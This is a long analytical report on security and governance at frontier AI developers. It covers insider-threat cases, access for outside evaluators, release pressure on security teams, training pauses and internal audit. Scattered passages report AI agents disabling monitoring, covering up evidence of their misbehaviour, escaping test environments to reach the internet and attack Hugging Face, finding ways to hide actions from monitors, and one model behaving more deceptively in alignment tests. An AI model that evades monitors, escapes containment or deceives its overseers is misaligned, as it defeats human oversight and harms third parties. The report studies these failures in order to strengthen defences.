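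OpenAI had a sound reason to investigate, because a rival could use a description of a model's design. The disappearing messages removed evidence that might have cleared the researchers or confirmed the suspicion. An employer may also have good legal reasons to keep personnel matters private. But the three said they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled, which makes it hard for their former colleagues to know what to avoid. If Wang's account is right, OpenAI also failed at basic access control for months before it dismissed her.

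Staff found the recorder in the conference room the day before the dismissals. Nothing published connects the two cases, but they illustrate why any insider-threat programme may have trouble telling a spy from a safety researcher. Investigators look for private contact with outsiders, encrypted messages and access to executives' information. A spy may leave those signs, but so may a safety researcher who works with an outside evaluator and has old permissions that nobody removed. Investigators need help from someone who understands safety work, and that person shouldn't be a manager whom the researcher has criticised.

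Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but unexplained dismissals are likely to cause such fear. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI, had described a similar "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI.

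The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but that has not happened so far. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, though it said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. One METR employee and one Redwood employee carried out the test. In November OpenAI signed METR as one of its four assessors.

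### Reporting channels and rules for talking to outsiders

A protected reporting channel lets employees raise a concern without going through the manager responsible, and shields them from retaliation. In 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risks, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that staff reportedly had no way to give information confidentially to that year's inquiry into Altman's conduct. Anthropic's policy now allows anonymous reports.

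Such a channel would probably not have saved Aschenbrenner's job, because he had already reached the directors and his trouble came afterwards. Whistleblower law or the company's own rules would have to cover a later dismissal on other grounds. OpenAI could, for instance, have its board's Safety and Security Committee examine the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety or security concern. This need not protect a real spy, because security staff could suspend the person's access at once and decide about the job later.

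A reporting channel would not have helped the three researchers much either, since most of the disputed contact was part of their ordinary work. Their letter asked OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". A written rule could list the approved organisations, topics and messaging systems, and name someone to decide doubtful cases. Anthropic took a step in this direction in October when it encouraged staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, except in a few listed categories, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Clear rules also help security staff, who can then enforce a specific prohibition instead of a general idea of trust.

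### Logged access for safety staff

A company can also give safety researchers temporary access to restricted material and log what they open. Researchers have to give a reason but don't have to prove in advance that a file matters. Anthropic planned something similar for its weights in 2024. Using the same method for code and test results would preserve some of the freedom to look around that need-to-know access removes.

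Logs can help settle disputes. A reliable record could show how often Wang opened the executive's messages, though not whether she did so by mistake. But a manager could also use a log to see which employees have been looking into a troubled project and identify critics. Logged access is therefore safer for researchers if the project's managers can't read the log.

The logs also need protection from AI agents. In an October post, METR warned that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It urged developers to treat the tools that record misbehaviour as "security-critical infrastructure". OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task.

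### Secure rooms for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can study secret material in a secure room, on the developer's own machines, without taking copies away. Anthropic announced a broader form of access in October 2026. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade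 secrets.

This kind of access has already proved useful. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where explicitly noted. Readers can therefore learn whether redactions matter without seeing the redacted material. Access can also improve security. In separate three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, outside testers found new vulnerabilities in both companies' agent monitoring.

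Evaluators give attackers another target. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an API key for public models and, in a later incident, probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping secret material on the developer's machines reduces this risk but makes it easier for the developer to watch the evaluator. A developer that learned the test questions could train its model to pass the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, and that existing methods protect it poorly.

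Employees who talk to evaluators need privacy as well. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would let employees speak to someone outside the company without breaking its rules. Wang doubts that employees will use these interviews, because she fears that after the dismissals they will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

Anthropic also withholds its models' architectures, or internal designs, even from METR, because it considers these designs especially likely to leak. The caution is understandable, since a person can memorize a design. But a model's architecture helps determine how much of its reasoning people can read, so the rule may keep evaluators from examining the change that worried OpenAI's researchers. A developer might instead tell a few named evaluators how much reasoning a new model does between the steps it writes down,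 and keep the rest of the design secret.

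## How release pressure acts on security teams, and when security has prevailed

A security team that learns of a weakness needs time to fix it, and a launch date makes that time harder to get. By the time a model is nearly ready, sales staff have promised it to customers and a rival may be about to announce something similar. Managers can estimate what another week would cost, but nobody can estimate as confidently how much safer that week would make the model or its weights.

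### How a deadline weakens a security team

A fixed launch date can lead staff to neglect security even when no executive tells them to. If training finishes two weeks late and the launch date stays the same, there are two fewer weeks for the remaining work. That work often includes security reviews, since reviewers need something finished to examine. With less time, reviewers may repeat the checks they ran on the previous model and leave out the new ones.

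A product manager who can't meet a requirement in time may ask for an exception, or may have the power to grant one. Some exceptions are sensible, such as launching with an old logging system that engineers have promised to replace within a month. But someone has to enforce that promise, and by then the same people are preparing the next launch.

A company can also meet its deadline by promising to defend against fewer attackers. If the controls on employees aren't ready, it can drop employees from the threat model and pass the remaining checks. Anthropic's narrowing of its insider standard in May 2025, shortly before the standard took effect, looks from the outside like an example. Anthropic gave a different reason, and no published evidence shows that the launch of Claude Opus 4 drove the change.

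Security and product teams also compete for the same engineers. Keeping an engineer on a product for another month can give a manager a new feature to point to, while a month of successful security work may produce nothing that anyone notices. OpenAI and Anthropic moved engineers from products to security in 2026, but managers had initially assigned those engineers to products.

The handling of warnings is the most serious problem, because warnings could correct all the other problems. An employee's warning usually goes up to the executive responsible for the launch, who must weigh an uncertain danger against a date already given to customers and may sincerely conclude that the danger is small. The warning then goes no further unless the employee can take it to someone with no stake in the launch date.

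Outsiders can see some of these effects more easily than others. A narrower threat model may appear in a published policy, and an exception may leave a record. But a review skipped for lack of time leaves almost no trace, so the public tends to hear about it only after an incident or when an employee talks to a reporter.

### What a delay is worth

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors, proposed the best-known economic model of security spending in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In simplified form, a company faces a probability *v* that an attacker will succeed if it spends nothing more on security, and a loss *L* if that happens. Its expected loss is therefore *vL*. If it spends an amount *z*, the probability falls to *S(z, v)*, and the net benefit of the spending is:

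[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*

The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that more spending always helps, but that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. For two broad families of *S*, they proved that the best amount to spend is at most 1/*e* (about 37 percent) of the expected loss.

The number arises in a simple case where each extra dollar removes the same proportion, *k*, of the remaining risk, so that *S* = *v* × *e*^(−*kz*). The best spending is then ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*. This share peaks at 1/*e* when *x* = *e*. It is smaller when security measures work very well, because the company needs only a few of them, and when they work badly, because few are worth buying.

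The 37 percent figure is a maximum, and the right amount is often far lower. The maximum also depends on how risk responds to spending. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that under other risk functions that satisfy Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions, the best spending could reach 50 percent of the expected loss.

In the original model, *L* includes only the company's own losses. In a 2015 paper, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added the losses borne by others. Counting those losses raises the ceiling on worthwhile spending by up to 37 percent of others' expected losses. A company that counts only its own losses has no reason to spend this additional money.

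The same reasoning applies to delaying a launch to improve security. The figures in this example are invented. A developer finds a weakness in the servers that hold its new model's weights. Repairing it before launch would take four weeks and cost $200 million in lost profit. The chance that someone will steal the weights is 4 percent if the developer launches on time and 1 percent if it waits. A theft would cost the developer $3 billion and everyone else $20 billion.

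| Invented example | Developer's own accounts | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $3 billion | $23 billion |
| Expected loss avoided by waiting (3 percentage points) | $90 million | $690 million |
| Cost of the delay | $200 million | $200 million |
| Net result of waiting | Loss of $110 million | Gain of $490 million |

Waiting is a bad investment for the developer, though a good one for society. The delay would cost the developer far more than the Gordon-Loeb ceiling, which is 37 percent of the expected loss. Without the delay, the developer's expected loss is $120 million, so the ceiling is about $44 million.

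The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the repair reduced the chance of theft by only half a percentage point, waiting would not be worthwhile even for society. Waiting would benefit the developer, on the other hand, if a theft would cost it more than about $6.7 billion. A security chief who asks for four weeks has to defend an estimate like "3 percentage points" against a sales forecast that looks much more reliable.

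The model also treats the company as a single decision-maker. In practice, the executive blamed for a late launch may have left by the time anyone discovers a theft. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so it would bear only part of the losses from the worst catastrophes.

### The warnings reported at OpenAI

A New York Times article of 29 September 2026, carried by DT Next, gives the most specific report of a company putting a deadline ahead of a warning. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

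The Straits Times ran the same article under the headline *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which is slightly inaccurate because the executives did reply. Their reply is more revealing than silence would have been because it gives the release date as the reason. Times reporters viewed messages in which the employees raised their concerns, though the article doesn't make clear whether they also saw the executives' reply.

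The employees had identified the right kind of weakness, since OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the tests that led to the attack. But the article does not identify the tests the employees meant, so it is unclear whether more monitoring in response to their emails would have caught the agents.

Two employees also told the Times that workers had raised concerns for months about testing, and had asked about vulnerabilities in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said leaders dismissed these questions or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and had slowed some of its AI development, but he acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. In his printed reply, he did not address the exchange about the release date.

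Other failures in the article have no obvious connection with a launch. When the security firm Hacktron showed how it had broken into OpenAI's systems, the resistance came from the security chief himself. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised. The Objective-See Foundation's report on exposed chat logs stalled in the programme meant to receive such reports, and OpenAI eventually paid $500 for it. These cases suggest that OpenAI's security programme was immature and would have had trouble with warnings even without a deadline.

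Reuters' November report in NDTV covers years of warnings to OpenAI's executives and directors, including Aschenbrenner's memo, and describes fewer individual decisions. Employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology relatively easily. The complaints lasted for years, so no single launch can explain them, and if the sources are right, management consistently favored speed.

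Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar claim under his own name, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. His claim was about the industry's leaders in general, and he did not tie it to a particular decision.

OpenAI's spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources both said the company had restricted access to sensitive work, so at least some of the complaints seem to have led to changes.

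Neither news organisation named the employees behind the main allegations, and the two groups of sources may overlap. Both relied on people who were unhappy enough to talk, and an employee whose warning led to a prompt fix has little reason to call a reporter. The articles are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders sometimes put speed ahead of security, but they can't show how often security staff won or lost such arguments.

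The complaint predates the 2026 incidents. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Jan Leike accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety when he resigned in 2024. A 2025 article in The Atlantic, summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, described Altman as seemingly trying to get around safety processes "for expediency" shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in 2023. By then, the board had learned that the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases, had been breached and that Altman had not been open about it. The article drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees.

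### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in late September 2026, had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 frontier models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October.

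News reports disagree about David Robinson's title at OpenAI. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of the Safety Systems team, but also lists Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* calls Robinson a Safety Transparency Lead. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* similarly describes him as a leader on the Safety Systems team who oversaw safety transparency. He was probably a senior member of the team under Heidecke.

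Robinson wrote that OpenAI takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He particularly objected to "iterative deployment", the company's practice of releasing a system, finding problems, and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

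Iterative deployment helps developers address ordinary misuse, because customers reveal problems that testers didn't think of and developers can then correct them. It helps much less with weight security, because developers can't fix a stolen copy.

The pace of launches may also stop a company from changing how it launches. If each release begins as soon as the last one ends, nobody has time to redesign the review. Tom's Hardware reported that Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but found this nearly impossible at OpenAI's pace.

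Robinson's evidence mostly concerns model safety, since he did not work on company security or the protection of weights. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his alone. A month before the news of his departure, he wrote that OpenAI was "changing significantly by the day", but doubted that it was changing fast enough. OpenAI responded to the essay by saying, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

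### Evidence from other developers

Evidence that deadlines weaken security at other companies is much thinner. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter about how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Tech Brew (2026) also quoted him on constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He may have meant commercial pressure, but in the quoted remarks he does not identify a release, a deadline or a security decision.

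DT Next reported that Google has disclosed test-environment escapes like those at Anthropic and Meta. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has criticised OpenAI since leaving it, told the Times that the problem was partly OpenAI's because its security was very bad, but that other companies were not much better. Containment failed at several developers, but the escapes don't show that anyone had cut a security review short to meet a release date.

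Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge to pause is better evidence of competitive pressure because it comes from the company itself. Anthropic's security team knows in advance that the company considers some delays unacceptable if competitors keep going.

OpenAI may look worse partly because people watch it more closely. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*, Brockman said the company is so prominent that every staff departure receives unusual scrutiny. He has an interest in saying so, but complaints about OpenAI's security probably receive unusual scrutiny too. The lack of similar reports about Google DeepMind or Meta could mean that their teams face less pressure, or that fewer of their employees talk to reporters.

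### When developers stopped work

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly paused work because of security or safety problems. Several pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Trigger | Length | Had harm occurred? | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
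| Anthropic stopped cyber tests from 23 July and paused its riskier training environments | The company; no individual named | A review of its own tests, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Several weeks for the training environments | Yes, since April | Testing has resumed |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, announced 18 August | Company leadership; Altman gave the reasons | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | Yes | Yes |
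| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | Company leadership | The same | Until 28 August | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models in September | The company; no individual named | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days | An escape, which OpenAI says it contained | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | The company; the head of safety gave the reasons | Poor results in internal tests | Open-ended | Not from this release | Apparently not, as of October |

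EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported that Altman justified the August pause by saying that capabilities had advanced quickly and that OpenAI had promised to intervene if they began to outpace its safety work. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any task that could execute code or reach the internet. It then set up a more restricted way to run code and assessed each task before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

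The pause disrupted OpenAI's work. In Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), Brockman recalled slowing several training runs and a painful overhaul of many internal processes. Competitors had no obligation to wait, and PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration in its headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's public account described the two-week pause in the past tense, so training had probably restarted by the time the public heard about it.

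OpenAI later disclosed in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the largest run on 28 August. Four days after the restart, it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet despite the new safeguards. OpenAI reviewed its records and found other unauthorised connections that nobody had noticed, DT Next reported. The August pause led to stricter controls, but OpenAI restarted the run before finding some of the remaining gaps.

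During the September pause, OpenAI tested its defences more aggressively by setting teams of AI agents to break out of the research environments. The agents succeeded. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that would take considerable effort, and the July agents had been very persistent.

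OpenAI restarted frontier AI training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published the vulnerabilities they found in a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By these accounts, OpenAI decided on its own evidence that it was safe to resume.

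OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September, while the September training pause was still in effect. A security team can get a training pause more easily than a delay to a launch that customers expect, because a pause delays future products but the company can keep selling finished ones.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that release pressure does not always prevail. The company cancelled it because of its own test results, before any customer had used the model. Voice of Sikkim, a regional news site, reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. DT Next attributed the decision to security concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. The two accounts are compatible, since a model that deceives its overseers is also hard to contain.

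Two circumstances made this decision easier. It came eight days after the September escape, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing. GPT-6.1 Sol was also ready to launch the next day, so OpenAI could disappoint some customers and still have something to sell. It would be harder to delay the company's only new product after a year without incidents.

In October OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was still holding back a next-generation model, presumably GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety and alignment work. She added that this did not involve a major shift of computing power towards safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was shifting resources towards safety. Both may be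 right if the company moved engineers but left the division of computing power much as it was. Brockman told Bloomberg that he leaves most decisions about research computing to "Mark or Jakob", apparently Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who lead OpenAI's research. Safety researchers who want more computing power therefore have to persuade the people responsible for building better models.

Anthropic halted its cyber tests as a precaution before it had found the three break-ins, although the harm had already happened. It said in its 31 August post that it had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. ITPro later reported that Anthropic had resumed testing.

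No published account describes a chief information security officer ordering one of these pauses over an executive's objection. Security prevailed when the company's leaders agreed with it, usually after an incident. This is consistent with OpenAI employees' accounts that warnings earlier in the year led to no action. In terms of the Gordon-Loeb model, the attack on Hugging Face made a breach look more likely and, through investigations and damage to its reputation, made OpenAI bear some of the losses that would otherwise have fallen on others.

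Waiting for an incident can even be rational. In a 2003 paper, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued that a company may do well to postpone part of its security spending until a breach shows how serious the threat is, because it then wastes less money on threats that never appear. The argument assumes that the company survives the first breach and can act on the lesson, so it applies poorly to weight theft, where the first breach may do the decisive harm.

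### Commercial reasons to protect the weights

Commercial pressure can also favour security, since someone who stole a model's weights could undercut the company that paid to train it. Friar said OpenAI's business is split roughly evenly between consumers and companies, and corporate customers commonly ask suppliers to prove that customer data will be safe. Altman has said that confidence in the safety of powerful models will increasingly determine how fast developers can proceed.

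This argument shows a weakness in the invented example. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic plan stock market listings that would make them among the most valuable companies in the world. If the theft of a leading model removed even a small part of that value, the developer's own loss could easily exceed the $6.7 billion at which a four-week delay becomes worthwhile, so a purely selfish developer might choose to wait.

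Commercial incentives are therefore likely to protect the weights better than they protect outsiders. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a research environment and broke into Hugging Face, the first victim was another company, and OpenAI's customers had no way to inspect that environment. Buyers can ask for a certificate covering the service they use, but they are unlikely to ask how researchers test an unreleased model.

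The reported history at OpenAI still doesn't fit this view well. The employees who spoke to Reuters were worried about the company's own technical secrets, which it had strong commercial reasons to guard. One explanation is that this kind of theft is hard to detect. A competitor that copies a training method doesn't announce it, so the managers who saved time on security never face the consequences. The planned listings could strengthen or weaken security, since investors want growth as well as protection for what they are buying. Reuters noted that additional security might complicate the companies' plans.

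### When the developer also sells cybersecurity

OpenAI now hopes to make a great deal of money from cybersecurity. Friar expects it to be "a big driver of our business", though she gave no revenue forecast. The headline of The Information's *OpenAI’s Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry* suggests that OpenAI wants cybersecurity to become a bigger business than coding. In August, the month it announced its training pause, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives approved security firms access to advanced models. In September CrowdStrike, a large security company, announced that it would add OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber to its platform.

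This business could strengthen OpenAI's own defences. The company can use the tools it sells to find flaws in its own code, and it has a commercial reason to prevent break-ins, because a security seller that is repeatedly breached will struggle to keep customers. The tools may also do a lot of good outside OpenAI. The company argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, that defenders have a limited period in which to use advanced AI before powerful attack tools become widely available.

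The argument that defenders have only a short time to prepare also adds to the pressure to release. If it is right, every week of delay harms defenders, so an executive who wants to launch can cite security as a reason. A chief information security officer who asks for four more weeks to protect the weights then has to counter both a sales forecast and the claim that waiting makes the world less safe. That claim may be true, but the company making it earns money if people believe it, and it applies only if attackers don't obtain the weights.

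OpenAI also has a commercial reason to present its failures as lessons for its customers. Brockman called the Hugging Face attack a window into future automated attacks and said every organisation needs to improve its security. The advice is reasonable, but it also encourages demand for OpenAI's products and shifts attention from why the company's test environment failed to what other companies should buy. Brockman was due to host 300 security leaders at OpenAI's headquarters on 3 September and announce wider access to the company's tools (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*). Two days earlier, OpenAI had placed Astra at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

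The safety team has to measure the danger of a model's hacking skill, which the sales team wants to advertise. The main worry is that commercial hopes could lead OpenAI to understate the danger. The Astra decision counts against this, because the Critical label brought stricter controls and a narrower release. Nothing published shows that sales targets have changed a threshold decision.

The conflict is more plausible in day-to-day management. Brockman is reportedly involved in both OpenAI's security decisions and its move into the cybersecurity business, so he may have to decide whether an engineer should repair an internal system or finish a tool for a customer. Outside security firms can have a similar conflict. A firm that builds its own products on OpenAI's models has something to lose by publishing a harsh assessment of OpenAI's defences, so OpenAI would do better to choose security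 auditors that are not its business partners.

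## What laws and independent checks require of developers

In banking, the managers who profit from a risk may also judge how serious it is. Many banks and other large companies address this with the three-lines model, in which managers run the business and its controls, specialists oversee those managers, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. AI developers could divide the work in the same way, and some of the rules that now apply to them encourage it.

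### Where safety and security teams fit

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could divide responsibility for managing risk. Research and product managers would be responsible for the risks of their own projects, under the executive in charge of research or products. Risk, legal and compliance staff would advise those managers and challenge their decisions. A separate internal audit unit would tell the board whether the arrangement worked.

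The table places safety and security staff in this scheme. The placement is an inference from what each team does.

| Line | Safety work | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and staff who run controls | Training a model to refuse dangerous requests; running filters | Managing access to weights; isolating test environments |
| Specialists who oversee them | Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold | Setting security rules; reviewing requests for exceptions |
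| Internal auditors | Checking whether the tests and judgments are reliable | Checking whether the rules work and staff follow them |

Most safety and security teams do both of the first two kinds of work. If a CISO's engineers control access to the weights and the CISO also certifies that this control is adequate, the CISO is judging their own department's work. Schuett suggested grouping lawyers with the managers if they are responsible for compliance and with the overseers if they only advise, a test that also suits security teams. He thought companies should generally avoid giving oversight duties to technical safety teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

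In this model, the overseers challenge managers but do not make their decisions. RAND's SL4 benchmark is more demanding because it includes a security team that can refuse compromises. A developer that copied a bank's organisation chart could therefore employ many capable overseers and still fall short of SL4.

The model spread widely after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organisation used it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that overseers sit too close to the people seeking profits, lack the expertise to challenge them, and see only what managers choose to show them. OpenAI's decision to put safety and research under one vice president creates the first of these problems. Critics also say that when several groups share responsibility for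 a risk, each may assume another is dealing with it.

The evidence for internal audit on its own is somewhat better. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. But passing an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the actual risk.

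### The argument for internal audit

Schuett (2024) made the fullest case for an internal audit unit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and those executives may tell the directors what they want to hear. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board and can tell it how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is.

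Auditors could examine how an AI developer chooses its safety tests and sit in on discussions of the results. They could hire a red team to attack the company's systems and check whether the company follows recognised standards for secure software. They could also find out whether staff really apply the frontier safety policy. Schuett considered this last check especially important because a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate.

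Schuett also proposed that employees could take concerns to internal auditors, who do not answer to the managers an employee might be complaining about. Because these auditors work inside the company, the employee would not have to disclose secrets to an outsider. Schuett acknowledged that internal auditors do not typically do this job.

An auditor might have caught some of the weaknesses that OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack. For example, the company had not settled who could approve a restart after an incident. An auditor could have discovered that by asking three managers the same question, without knowing much about AI. Discovering that the chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the cybersecurity tests would have required more technical knowledge.

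Internal auditors are independent but have little authority. They cannot stop a release, but they can report a serious weakness to the directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive. The auditors' value therefore depends on whether the directors read their reports and act on them.

Schuett discussed three further limits of audits. First, they slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thought auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by more weeks or months. Second, senior managers tend to find informal ways to influence auditors. Third, few people know both auditing and AI, so a developer would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

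Schuett concluded from public evidence that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. A developer could have one without announcing it. In his 2022 paper, he had noted that Microsoft and Alphabet did have internal auditors, but that audit teams at large technology companies often neglected the risks AI poses to society.

### What to audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the people who govern it.

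A model audit checks whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behaviour and whether filters block harmful answers. It examines the source of the danger directly, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. Its findings also go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards, and it does not show whether a thief could copy the weights.

Weight security belongs in a system audit, along with access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Auditors can borrow methods from ordinary computer security, and their findings stay valid longer because these systems change more slowly than models. A system audit can establish whether the company would notice an intruder, but not how much damage the intruder could do with the model.

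A governance audit examines who makes decisions, what information they have, and whether warnings reach them. It is the cheapest of the three because it relies mainly on interviews and documents, but it can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known flaws unrepaired before attackers breached it in 2017.

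Most outside checks of frontier developers focus on their models. Outside firms also certify developers' security, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks company-wide governance or compliance with frontier safety policies. The OpenAI failures of May to July 2026 were largely in systems and governance, so a company that audited only its models would probably have missed them.

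### Who should audit, and how often

| Choice | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Own employees | They know the company, and secrets stay inside it | Outsiders may not trust their findings |
| Own head of audit with outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with outside expertise | Responsibilities can become confused |
| An outside firm | Quick to set up, and looks independent | Must receive sensitive material; knows the company less well |
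| Annual audits | Predictable, and the usual practice in other industries | Findings may be out of date within months |
| Audits every three or six months | More current findings | Take much of the audited teams' time |
| Audits after an unexpected event | Can deliver limited findings in six to eight weeks | Disrupt teams that may already be handling an incident |
| Continuous automated checks | Find problems almost at once | Expensive, and someone has to check the checking software |

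Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The company can then reserve its most sensitive material for its own auditors, or even for the head of audit alone. It can also change the balance between in-house and outside auditors over time. Monzo, a British online bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

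No staffing arrangement guarantees independence. An outside firm may hope to sell the developer consulting or software. An employee who moves from the safety team to internal audit may check controls they helped design, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a waiting period. That rule will be hard to follow if few people have the necessary skills.

Annual audits suit reporting lines and other arrangements that change slowly. They are less useful for AI agents, whose abilities can outgrow a test environment between audits. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign carried out mostly by AI. Auditing everything every quarter would exhaust the teams being audited, so it makes sense to check weight access and test environments more often than board procedures, and again whenever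 a much more capable model arrives.

### What auditors need to see

Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need. This creates a security problem for a frontier developer, because an auditor who can copy the weights is one more person a spy could bribe or impersonate.

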